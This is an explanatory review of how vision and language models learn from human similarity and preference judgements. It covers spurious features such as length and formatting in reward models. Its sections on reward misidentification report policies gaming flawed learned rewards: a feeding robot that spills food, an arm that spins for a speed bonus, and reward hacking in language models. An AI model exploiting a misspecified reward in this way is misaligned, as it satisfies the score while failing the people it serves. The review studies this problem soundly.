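Repainting pictures changes which features predict the label. Researchers can also leave the pictures unchanged and collect similarity judgements as a different kind of feedback. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least resembles the others, leaving the pair they judge most similar.

A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, its *representation*. Let S_ab be the dot product of the representations of pictures a and b, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It tends to be large when the two lists are alike. The model's probability that a and b are the closest pair is

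P(a and b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the pair that the person left together. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two candidates to three, with pairs of pictures as the candidates.

A model might give a lizard and a fern a similarity of 2, perhaps because both are green, a dog and the lizard 1, and the dog and the fern 0. The model's probabilities that each pair is the most similar are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a person picks the fern as the odd one out, the loss is 1.41. The slope of the loss with respect to each similarity gives the direction and strength of the correction. Training raises the dog-lizard similarity with a strength of 0.76. It lowers the similarity of the lizard and the fern, which the model wrongly grouped together, with a strength of 0.67, and that of the dog and the fern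 with a strength of 0.09.

The reason for a single judgement is unclear, since the person may have grouped the dog with the lizard because both are animals or because both have legs. Only many triplets together can narrow it down.

Without such training, models match people rather poorly. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* split the representations of 162 vision models into separate dimensions. The half of each model's dimensions that recurred most across models predicted human odd-one-out choices with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the more model-specific half and 33% for guessing.

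### Teaching a model the human hierarchy

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) reported the largest gains from this kind of feedback in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*). They argued that vision models represent fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. A dog and a fish look different, but people group them as animals.

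Their human data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. These objects form over a billion possible triplets, so the answers cover less than half a percent of them. To get more answers, the researchers trained a model to imitate people, then used its answers to train other models.

1. They took SigLIP, a model trained on images with text, and learned a linear transformation of its representations that fitted the human answers. A penalty kept the transformation close to a plain rescaling, to preserve which pictures were near neighbours. The accuracy of this *teacher* on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.7% set by disagreement among people.
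2. They grouped the ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters using the teacher's representations. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for all three possible pairs.
3. They fine-tuned several *student* models to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

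The probabilities matter because people often disagree. If the loss used only the most popular answer, a triplet that split people almost evenly would count the same as one on which everybody agreed. Muttenthaler and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the spread of human answers and trained the teacher to match it.

To test the students, they collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people. It has coarse triplets (pictures from three different categories), fine triplets (three pictures from one category) and class-boundary triplets (two pictures from one category and one from another). The table gives the range of accuracy across models.

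| Triplets | Before alignment | After alignment | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Coarse judgements improved most, as the researchers had predicted. The models could score higher than the human figure on these because the target was the majority answer, and one person often disagrees with the majority. The student models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large multimodal models, did about as well as the better unaligned vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the aligned ones.

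Alignment moved the models' representations of pictures from the same everyday category closer together, brought those from the same broad category somewhat closer, and moved those from different broad categories apart. In one classifier, lizards had been near some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. After alignment, they were near other animals.

The changes also helped with ordinary classification. The researchers froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its representations. With a single labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets. All models improved on BREEDS, which tests a classifier on subtypes of a category that were missing from its training data. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong.

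Some of this could come from SigLIP rather than from people, because the students learned from a strong model's representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an aligned model with an unaligned control. On the triplets where the two gave different answers, every human participant agreed more often with the aligned model. This is good evidence that the human data changed how the model judges similarity, but less direct evidence about the source of the classification gains.

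### When human similarity makes a model worse

An earlier experiment had more mixed results. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several vision models on NIGHTS, a dataset of 20,000 triplets of synthetic images. Each triplet has a reference image and two variations, and people chose the variation closer to the reference. The dataset keeps only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed. The training loss falls to zero once the chosen image is closer to the reference than the other by a fixed margin.

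The aligned models counted objects better in 35 of 36 comparisons, estimated depth better in 27 of 36 and divided images into labelled regions better in 16 of 20. They also retrieved images better, but they got worse at classifying natural images, the task on which Muttenthaler and colleagues later reported gains.

Much of the difference probably comes from the two kinds of judgement. The images in a NIGHTS triplet show roughly the same subject but vary in pose, layout, shape, colour and number of objects. People may therefore judge two pictures of the same kind of animal to be dissimilar, which is of little use to a model that has to give both the same label. THINGS compares different objects, so people's answers contain more information about categories. Many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects, and Sundaram and colleagues suspected that people's choices had taught the models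 to represent number even though nobody asked about it. In their tests, similarity datasets based on fine pixel-level differences or high-level meaning helped less than NIGHTS did.

The results also depend on how strongly training preserves the model's original representation. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarises earlier work in which a naive transformation towards human judgements damaged performance on other tasks. The gLocal method, which changes the global arrangement but preserves local neighbourhoods, maintained performance or improved it slightly. The penalties that Muttenthaler and colleagues used serve the same purpose.

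A later experiment suggests that the order of training also matters. In *Beginning With You*, Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025) used NIGHTS to initialise an image encoder before training it on a large set of images with text. They report better results across 29 classification benchmarks without task-specific fine-tuning, though on ImageNet the advantage appeared only after about 15 passes through the training data. So NIGHTS judgements need not harm classification if the model learns about categories afterwards, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of order.

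### Similarity and the core feature

A model that uses the wrong feature can still match people's similarity judgements well, just as it can score well on an ordinary accuracy test. If shape and texture give the same odd one out in 940 of 1,000 triplets, and people choose by shape in the other 60, a model that uses only texture agrees with people 94% of the time.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that measures of alignment can hide differences between systems when they average over many stimuli or fit a flexible mapping from one system's representations to the other's.

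"Human-like" also covers several properties that need not occur together. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examined whether more human-aligned models have features that people find easier to interpret. Agreement with people on coarse similarity correlated strongly with interpretability, but agreement on which parts of an image matter did not correlate significantly (coefficients between 0.14 and 0.30). The p-values suggest a comparison of six models, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a model that groups objects as people do may rely on different parts of the image.

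The best evidence that similarity training favours core features is that it moved the lizards away from the plants and improved results on BREEDS and ImageNet-A. In these tasks the category is the core feature, and colour or background can be a shortcut. But neither benchmark tests one named feature against another. A more direct test would run cue-conflict images, or images of birds on the wrong background, through the same model before and after alignment, and count how often its answers match each feature.

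Even a clear shift towards shape would help only on tasks that require shape. One of the ten datasets in the single-example test consists of textures, and for classifying them a child's preference for shape would be a shortcut. General similarity judgements don't show which features a task requires, because the people who gave them didn't know what the model would be used for. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context in similarity judgements, and that these judgements may vary between individuals and cultures.

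## What do preference labels leave undetermined?

People who give preference labels compare the kind of outputs the model will produce, so their judgements are closer to the task than general judgements of similarity. But a label records only which output the person preferred. If the preferred outputs were better in several ways at once, many different reward functions may fit the labels equally well.

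### Two features and one equation

An invented case shows this exactly. Suppose a reward model scores answers with a linear formula:

r = w1 × helpfulness + w2 × length

In every training pair, the better answer is 1 unit more helpful and 4 units longer, and people choose it 80% of the time.

1. The better answer's lead in score is w1 × 1 + w2 × 4. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so the model's probability for the better answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1 + 4·w2))).
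2. The loss is lowest when this probability equals the observed 80%. That requires w1 + 4·w2 = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386.
3. This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy it.

The table lists four of them and shows how each treats a new pair in which one answer is 1 unit more helpful but 4 units shorter than the other.

| w1 (helpfulness) | w2 (length) | Better answer, training pairs | More helpful answer, new pair |
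|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.693 | 0.173 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.082 | 0.326 | 80% | 23% |
| 0 | 0.347 | 80% | 20% |

More labels on pairs of this kind would only fix the sum more precisely.

Gradient descent still has to end somewhere. Each step changes the weights by

learning rate × (0.8 − the model's current probability) × (1, 4)

where (1, 4) is the difference between the two answers. Both weights start at zero, so the first probability is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.03 to w1 and 0.12 to w2. Every later step has the same proportion, because every pair has the same difference, so w2 is always 4 times w1. Putting that into the equation gives 17·w1 = 1.386, and so w = (0.082, 0.326), the third row of the table.

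Length now accounts for about 1.30 of the lead in score and helpfulness for 0.08. The ratio is 16 to 1 because length has four times the weight and the difference in length is four times as large. On the new pair, the more helpful answer's lead is 0.082 − 4 × 0.326 = −1.22, so its probability of being preferred is 1 / (1 + exp(1.22)), or about 23%. A policy that always chose the higher-scoring answer would choose the less helpful one every time.

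More agreement among the labellers would make this worse. If they chose the better answer 95% of the time, the weights would grow but stay in the same proportion, and the probability for the short, helpful answer would fall to 7%. A standard penalty on large weights doesn't help, because it also favours the 1-to-4 proportion.

The outcome also depends on the unit of length, which has nothing to do with what people want. With units four times as large, the training difference would be (1, 1), both weights would end at 0.693, and the model would assign each answer in the new pair a probability of 50%. Changing the unit works like changing the amplification factor in Hermann and colleagues' artificial data. Their proof that amplification doesn't bias linear networks concerned the best linear fit, but here infinitely many fits are equally good.

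### When a policy trains on the wrong reward

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes the same situation for agents that act. The true reward depends on one feature, but the learned reward comes to depend on another that is highly correlated with it in the training data. In one of the paper's gridworld tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recorded attempts that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, but an agent can calm the water by standing still anywhere.

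Each experiment was repeated with five random seeds. The quality of the results depended mostly on how often the learned reward function rewarded the spurious goal as if it were the real one. In a room with no obstacles, standard preference learning had an average return of 12.90 with a standard deviation of 8.20. This much variation between seeds is to be expected if the data don't determine which feature is learned.

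The feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head comes from a larger study by Tien and colleagues (2022, revised 2023). They trained rewards for three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a patient, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on a known reward, then recorded 324 attempts in which it took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs and labelled each by the known reward, without human labellers. Human error therefore can't explain the results, but the experiment doesn't show how people's own judgements would affect them. The number of pairs also overstates the variety in the data, since each attempt appears in 323 of them.

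They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

A policy can also fail because reinforcement learning did not find good behaviour. To check for this, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward. In all three tasks the worse policy scored higher, for example 277 against 124 in feeding, so the problem was the learned reward and not a failure to maximise it. They use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a learned reward has low test error but a policy that optimises it does badly under the true reward.

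The learned feeding reward depended on the spoon's position along the line towards the head, not its distance from the mouth. If the mouth is at 0 and positions in front of the face are negative, spoons at +5 and −5 are equally far from the mouth, but this reward is higher for the spoon at +5 than for one at −1, which is much closer.

The reaching arm folded up and spun. The learned reward had correctly ranked an attempt with a folded arm below a successful one in the test data, but it also gave a slight bonus for joint speed, because speed was slightly correlated with true reward in training. The arm spun so fast that this small bonus added up to a large reward. The scratching arm kept its tool near the itch and turned its last section in a circle, because the reward gave extra weight to the movements of two joints.

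These failures do not always occur. On a simulated running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, Tien and colleagues found a clearly misidentified reward only with the smallest dataset, which had 780 pairs. With 52,326 pairs, the learned reward scored the better policy higher.

### Distractors, noise and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what made misidentification worse.

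A distractor is an input that has no effect on the true reward. For the reaching arm, the joint angles and speeds are distractors, since the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used. Removing all of them drastically improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more were put back. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task. The spoon's position relative to the mouth does affect the true reward, but the learned reward depended on it in the wrong way. A reward model can therefore learn the wrong reward even when all its inputs are relevant.

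The itch-scratching reward was the hardest to repair. Scratching means touching the right place, moving the point of contact by some minimum distance and not pressing too hard. More data, a bigger network, no distractors, perfect labels and full information still didn't produce a policy that scratched. Adding an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred raised performance sharply. The original inputs already contained this information, but it was spread over several that matter only in combination, which made it hard to extract.

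To study noise, they simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. One chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to the early part of an attempt, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The first kind of labeller mislabelled under 3% of pairs. In the feeding task, the reward trained on its labels was closer to the true reward on the training states than the reward trained on noise-free labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies reached (0.164 against 0.130). Choosing between the two rewards by their distance on the training states would therefore have meant choosing the worse one.

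*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect of noise when a reward model picks the best of several answers. Noisy labels made the loss of true reward more pronounced, as did training the reward model on less data. But more data may not solve the problem when labels are noisy, because Tien and colleagues found that extra noisy comparisons appeared to make the policy worse.

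Performance fell most when the reward model couldn't observe features that had determined the preference labels. When the reward model for the feeding task had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had full information. The 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the individual success rates are best treated as rough. A policy that also couldn't observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. The robot could therefore feed the patient without this information, but the reward model needed it to learn the task from the labels. Without it, the reward model put too much weight on the distance to the mouth and on joint movements irrelevant to the task.

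### Why optimisation exposes the error

Test pairs resemble the training pairs, so the candidate features nearly always agree on them. Optimisation, however, pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, even if it is unlike the training pairs. While the features agree, the policy improves on both. Once the core feature offers little further gain, or is harder to raise, the policy can increase its score only by moving to states where the features disagree and the labels provide no guidance.

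In the linear case, helpfulness has a weight of 0.082 and length a weight of 0.326, so one extra unit of length raises the score about as much as four units of helpfulness. A policy that can pad an answer more easily than improve it will pad, and its score will rise even if each unit of padding reduces helpfulness by nearly four units. The training pairs never included such a trade, because the longer answer was always the more helpful one.

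To measure how far the policy moved from the reward model's training data, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the states in that data from those the policy reached, then estimated the divergence from its outputs. In the feeding task, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward model had full information and 45.7 when it could not observe the food. Penalising the policy for leaving familiar states made performance even worse, because the policy exploited errors in the penalty as well.

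The effect also appears in language models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a fixed reward model replaced human annotators and supplied the "true" reward. As the policy was optimised against a learned reward and moved away from its starting model, the true reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence between the two models, then stalled or fell. This result shows that a learned reward is more reliable near the starting model than far from it, but it doesn't identify which feature makes it less reliable.

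The problem occurs even in the simplest case, so it isn't just a defect of some fitting methods. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) that, for linear rewards like those in the two-feature case, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail. Zhu and colleagues also prove that a cautious version, which assumes the worst where there is little data, succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant cases well enough.

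### Which preferences does a model learn first?

In the two-feature case, the weight on length grew faster at every step because the answers differed more in length than in the other feature. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) proves a related result for language models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

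Im and Li use statements that fit or don't fit a persona, 500 of each. For example, the statement that one should treat others with kindness fits the agreeableness persona. They ask the model whether it would say each statement, and train it to prefer "Yes" for one group and "No" for the other. Before training, they take the model's last hidden state for every statement, a list of d numbers, and average it within each group. The distance between the two averages measures how *distinguishable* the preference is.

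The first theorem says that, with high probability,

change in the weights after t steps ≤ 6 × β′ × η × t × distance / √d

where η is the learning rate and β′ is a constant that sets the strength of DPO. Doubling the distance doubles the limit. An upper limit alone doesn't show that training is fast, but a second theorem gives a minimum rate at which the model's boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns towards the direction that separates the groups. This minimum also grows with the distance, though it holds only for a limited number of steps.

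When a model learns several preferences together, the first update is proportional to the average of their separating directions. How much the update improves the model on each preference depends on the dot product of that average with the preference's own direction. Suppose one preference has the direction (3, 0) and another (0, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5), and the dot products are 4.5 and 0.5. The first preference is three times as distinguishable as the second but gains nine times as much from the first step, because the ratio is squared, as it was when 4 to 1 became 16 to 1.

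The proofs rest on strong assumptions: training changes only the model's last layer, so the hidden states stay fixed; the spread of those states within each group is limited; and the answer is a single "Yes" or "No". Im and Li therefore also trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and loss again fell fastest for the more distinguishable personas. Of five personas, "subscribes to Buddhism" was the most distinguishable and "subscribes to average utilitarianism" the least. Im and Li caution that the theory may not carry over to other training methods, although DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward have the same optimum under mild assumptions.

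Each persona in these experiments also has its own statements and labels, so the model can eventually learn them all. The result therefore concerns the order of learning, and a preference learned late may still be learned well. The order matters more if training stops early, as it often does in fine-tuning, where one or two passes through the data are standard.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *WorldPM* about two features that do compete. They trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using users' votes as preference labels. Very early in training, a model picked the winner in 82% of the held-out pairs in which the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about level while the second rose slowly for the rest of training. A model that used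 only length would have scored 100% and 0%, so length was never the only feature this model used. But it relied on length too heavily at first and corrected this only gradually.

### Do larger reward models suffer less?

Tien and colleagues found that larger reward networks helped little. Performance improved steadily with size only in the feeding task, with the largest dataset. A larger network was closer than a smaller one to the true reward on the training states (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states its policy reached (0.707 against 0.598). These networks had a few hundred units and no pretraining, so the results are a poor guide to language models with billions of parameters.

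Wang and colleagues got more encouraging results with models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. As model size and training data grew, predictions depended less on length and formatting, and the models got steadily better at rejecting well-written answers that were wrong or off topic. Even so, the models' predictions still correlated more strongly with length than the voters' choices did. On tests of subjective preference, more training data brought no improvement at any model size. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because some of the tests reward longer answers.

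*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight openly released reward models on 967 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one. The flawed answers kept the length and structure of the good ones but had flaws such as citing fake authority or dropping a necessary caveat. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 67.5% of pairs. The best, with 8 billion, did so in 84.1%, and the largest, with 20 billion, in 79.9%. These models differ in training data as well as size, so the fairest comparison is within one family. InternLM2's accuracy rose from 70.0% at 1.8 billion parameters to 79.9% at 20 billion, but on flaws that imitate the surface of an expert answer, such as fake authority, it fell from 89.9% to 83.8%.

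Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the labels, and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each, they found the largest true gain obtainable by picking the answer with the highest learned score. At all three sizes, this gain grew slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by only about 40%. Their theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so it explains the effect of having too few comparisons but doesn't cover comparisons that fit two features equally well.

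*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger policies exploited a faulty reward less. However, a policy with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of two reward designs.

Larger reward models tend to be less affected, though not by every kind of flaw, and the improvement depends on what the labels contain. StackExchange voters sometimes preferred the shorter answer, so a model needed a better feature than length to predict those votes. The two-feature case has no pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred. A larger pretrained model might still do better there if it represented helpfulness in a form that was easier to extract, but a reward for length alone would fit the labels just as well.

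## Which features do language reward models learn from human feedback?

What a reward model can learn from human feedback depends on which features differ between the paired answers and which of those features the raters favour. Developers often know neither, and may have a hundred thousand labels with almost no record of the raters' reasons.

### Finding features in the labels

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds the features first and names them afterwards. Another approach is to guess a feature, such as politeness, and count how often people prefer the politer answer, but this finds only features that somebody thought to look for.

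1. They turn both answers into *embeddings*, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one list from the other. They then train a *sparse autoencoder* on the differences. This is a small network that has to rebuild its input from a few intermediate values, most of which must be zero. Here there are 32 values, of which about four are nonzero for a typical pair. Each value therefore tends to stand for one recurring difference, such as the use of emojis, and its sign shows which answer has more of it.
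2. A language model reads five pairs on which a value is large and describes the difference in a few words. A second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the autoencoder's values.
3. For each remaining feature, they fit a logistic regression to the labels:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × z + γ × difference in length)

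Here z is the feature's value, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts which answer is chosen when the difference in length is held fixed. For example, if β were 0.4, one standard deviation more of the feature would raise an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 60%. The researchers report the result as a change in win rate.

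The 32 values lose a fair amount of information. They predicted preferences with a score of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A short list of features describes some datasets much better than others. The 32 values did nearly as well as the reward model on LMArena, where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, but achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements.

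There is also some evidence that the features match the raters' reasons. Some raters had explained their choices in writing, but the method never used these explanations. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so they can show what a dataset is able to measure before anyone pays for ratings. The raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and those answers differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differ in content. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, more labels can't show whether the raters would have preferred a religious one.

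### What the raters favoured

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The table lists example features and their effect on the win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
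| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A reflective, essay-style answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
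| Tülu 3 mixture | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A short, minimal answer (−34) |

Raters in almost every dataset favoured direct answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some conflicted. HH-RLHF raters marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena voters marked down refusals. Reddit users and LMArena voters favoured flippant jokes, but HH-RLHF raters marked them down. Reddit users also liked a critical stance that stresses harms, which Community Alignment raters didn't.

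Developers often train on several such datasets at once. The conflicting preferences may cancel out, or the reward model may learn to detect which dataset a prompt resembles and score responses by that dataset's preferences. The second outcome would resemble Murray and colleagues' finding that models tie behaviours to incidental features of the prompt.

A reward model can learn the wrong feature even from a consistent preference. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, somebody asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and an answer told them to rent or buy second-hand for environmental reasons. The raters were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, which would make relevance the core feature and sustainability the shortcut. A reward model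 that generalises along the shortcut would also mark down sustainability in answers to people who had asked about it.

The researchers then tested how the votes against refusals affect a reward model. They took the LMArena pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature and swapped the winner and the loser. In these pairs, one chatbot had typically declined a toxic request and the other had complied. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing scores 25%. One trained after 1,000 swaps scored 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other subjects. Since only the labels changed, this is good evidence that a small number of votes had led the model to rate unsafe answers above safe ones.

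The regressions are weaker evidence about what influenced the raters, because they show that a feature is correlated with winning, and the real cause could be something else that accompanies it. The conference version of *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also notes that answer embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The difference between correlation and cause matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because a model can learn a feature that accompanied the winning answers whether or not it influenced anyone's choice.

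### Reading the scores of a reward model

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, examined the reward model directly. They used HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, and two small open reward models, one of which had trained on HH-RLHF in addition to the other's data. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which nobody had set out to teach. They then fitted

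score = constant for the prompt + sum of the β's of the features present + error

Each β estimates how many points a feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same. Before training on HH-RLHF, harmlessness had a β of −0.85, so harmless texts scored lower than harmful ones. After training, its β was 2.09, with scores on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The HH-RLHF labels therefore led the model to reward harmlessness, a core feature, and to give less weight to eloquence, a stylistic one.

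The later model still preferred the rejected text in 26% of pairs, down from 43%. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model agreed with the human label and the later one didn't. Some of this disagreement probably comes from errors in the labels. On pairs where both reward models disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human rater only 34% of the time. In 73% of all pairs, it found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models are all language models trained on overlapping kinds of text, so their agreement doesn't prove that the human was mistaken.

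The β's are correlations too. Revel and colleagues came closer to a causal test by having another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning the same. Agreement with the human labels dropped from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only sentiment had a significant effect, and it was small. The odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13% when the preferred text became less positive, and by about 12% when the rejected text became more positive. The test depends on GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels, some of which changed when a different model did the labelling.

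### Looking for feedback inside the policy

A policy may also learn something different from what its reward encourages. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, NeurIPS 2024) looked for the feedback in a fine-tuned model's activations. In their simplest task, they rewarded small models for continuing film reviews with positive words. They knew this reward exactly because they took each word's value from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4.

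The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that fine-tuning had changed most. They then compared the activations for sentences that differ in one word, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful", and treated the distance between "great" and "okay" as the model's implicit reward for "great". They trained a *probe*, a simple regression on the autoencoder's output, to predict such distances for other words, and compared its predictions with the true values. If people had rated "precious" as positive but the probe predicted a negative value, the model would have learned that part of the feedback wrongly. They repeated this with HH-RLHF and with a dataset that rewards toxic answers. As a check, GPT-4 described the autoencoders' features and judged which were relevant to the task. The features it selected were similar to the ones the probe relied on.

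A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. A language model can also distinguish "great" from "awful" before anyone rewards it for positive reviews, so part of the measured distance may predate the feedback. Showing that a pattern causes the behaviour would require changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### Separating the raters' preferences from the model's

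When a reward model favours long answers, it may be reproducing the raters' preference or adding a bias of its own. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities by showing people and models the same controlled pairs of answers. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Each pair consists of these two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting applies to both. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features and collected three human votes on each pair.

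They report *skew*, which is how often a model prefers the exaggerated version, and *miscalibration*, which is how often its choice conflicts with the human majority on the same pair. They need both because a model can prefer the exaggerated version as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual pairs.

Across the features, the models conflicted with the majority in 39.4% of cases. The presence of the exaggerated feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so on average people mildly disliked these features while the reward model tended to choose them.

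The largest conflicts were over jargon and vagueness, where the reward models contradicted the majority more than half the time. For jargon, a slight preference in the training data may have been enough to cause this. In a sample of that data, when only one of the two answers used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

#### Length

Raters slightly prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and 57.7% in PRISM. Some of this preference is for content rather than length itself. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people usually rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. In the Reddit data, concise, direct advice raised the win rate by 31 points, and long explanations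 or anecdotes raised it by 29.

In the controlled pairs, the models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and often went against the human majority. But the versions can differ in more than length. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise adds the arguably useful detail that 30 minutes a day of jogging or cycling is enough. Wang and colleagues' StackExchange models are better evidence that reward models add to the raters' preference for length, because they followed length more closely than the voters did.

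Optimisation then exaggerates any remaining bias. A reward model that has learned only that longer answers win 57% of the time scores them 0.28 points higher, but a policy that maximises the score will pick the longer answer every time.

*BiasReducer* (2026) provides 1,000 disambiguating pairs drawn from real LMArena votes. In each pair, people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always preferred the longer answer would get every pair wrong.

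#### Formatting

Raters' own preference for lists accounts for nearly all of the reward models' preference for them. In the sample of training data, when only one answer had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often, and they disagreed with the models on only about 15% of pairs. The rate may be higher in the controlled pairs because a list is more noticeable when nothing else changes.

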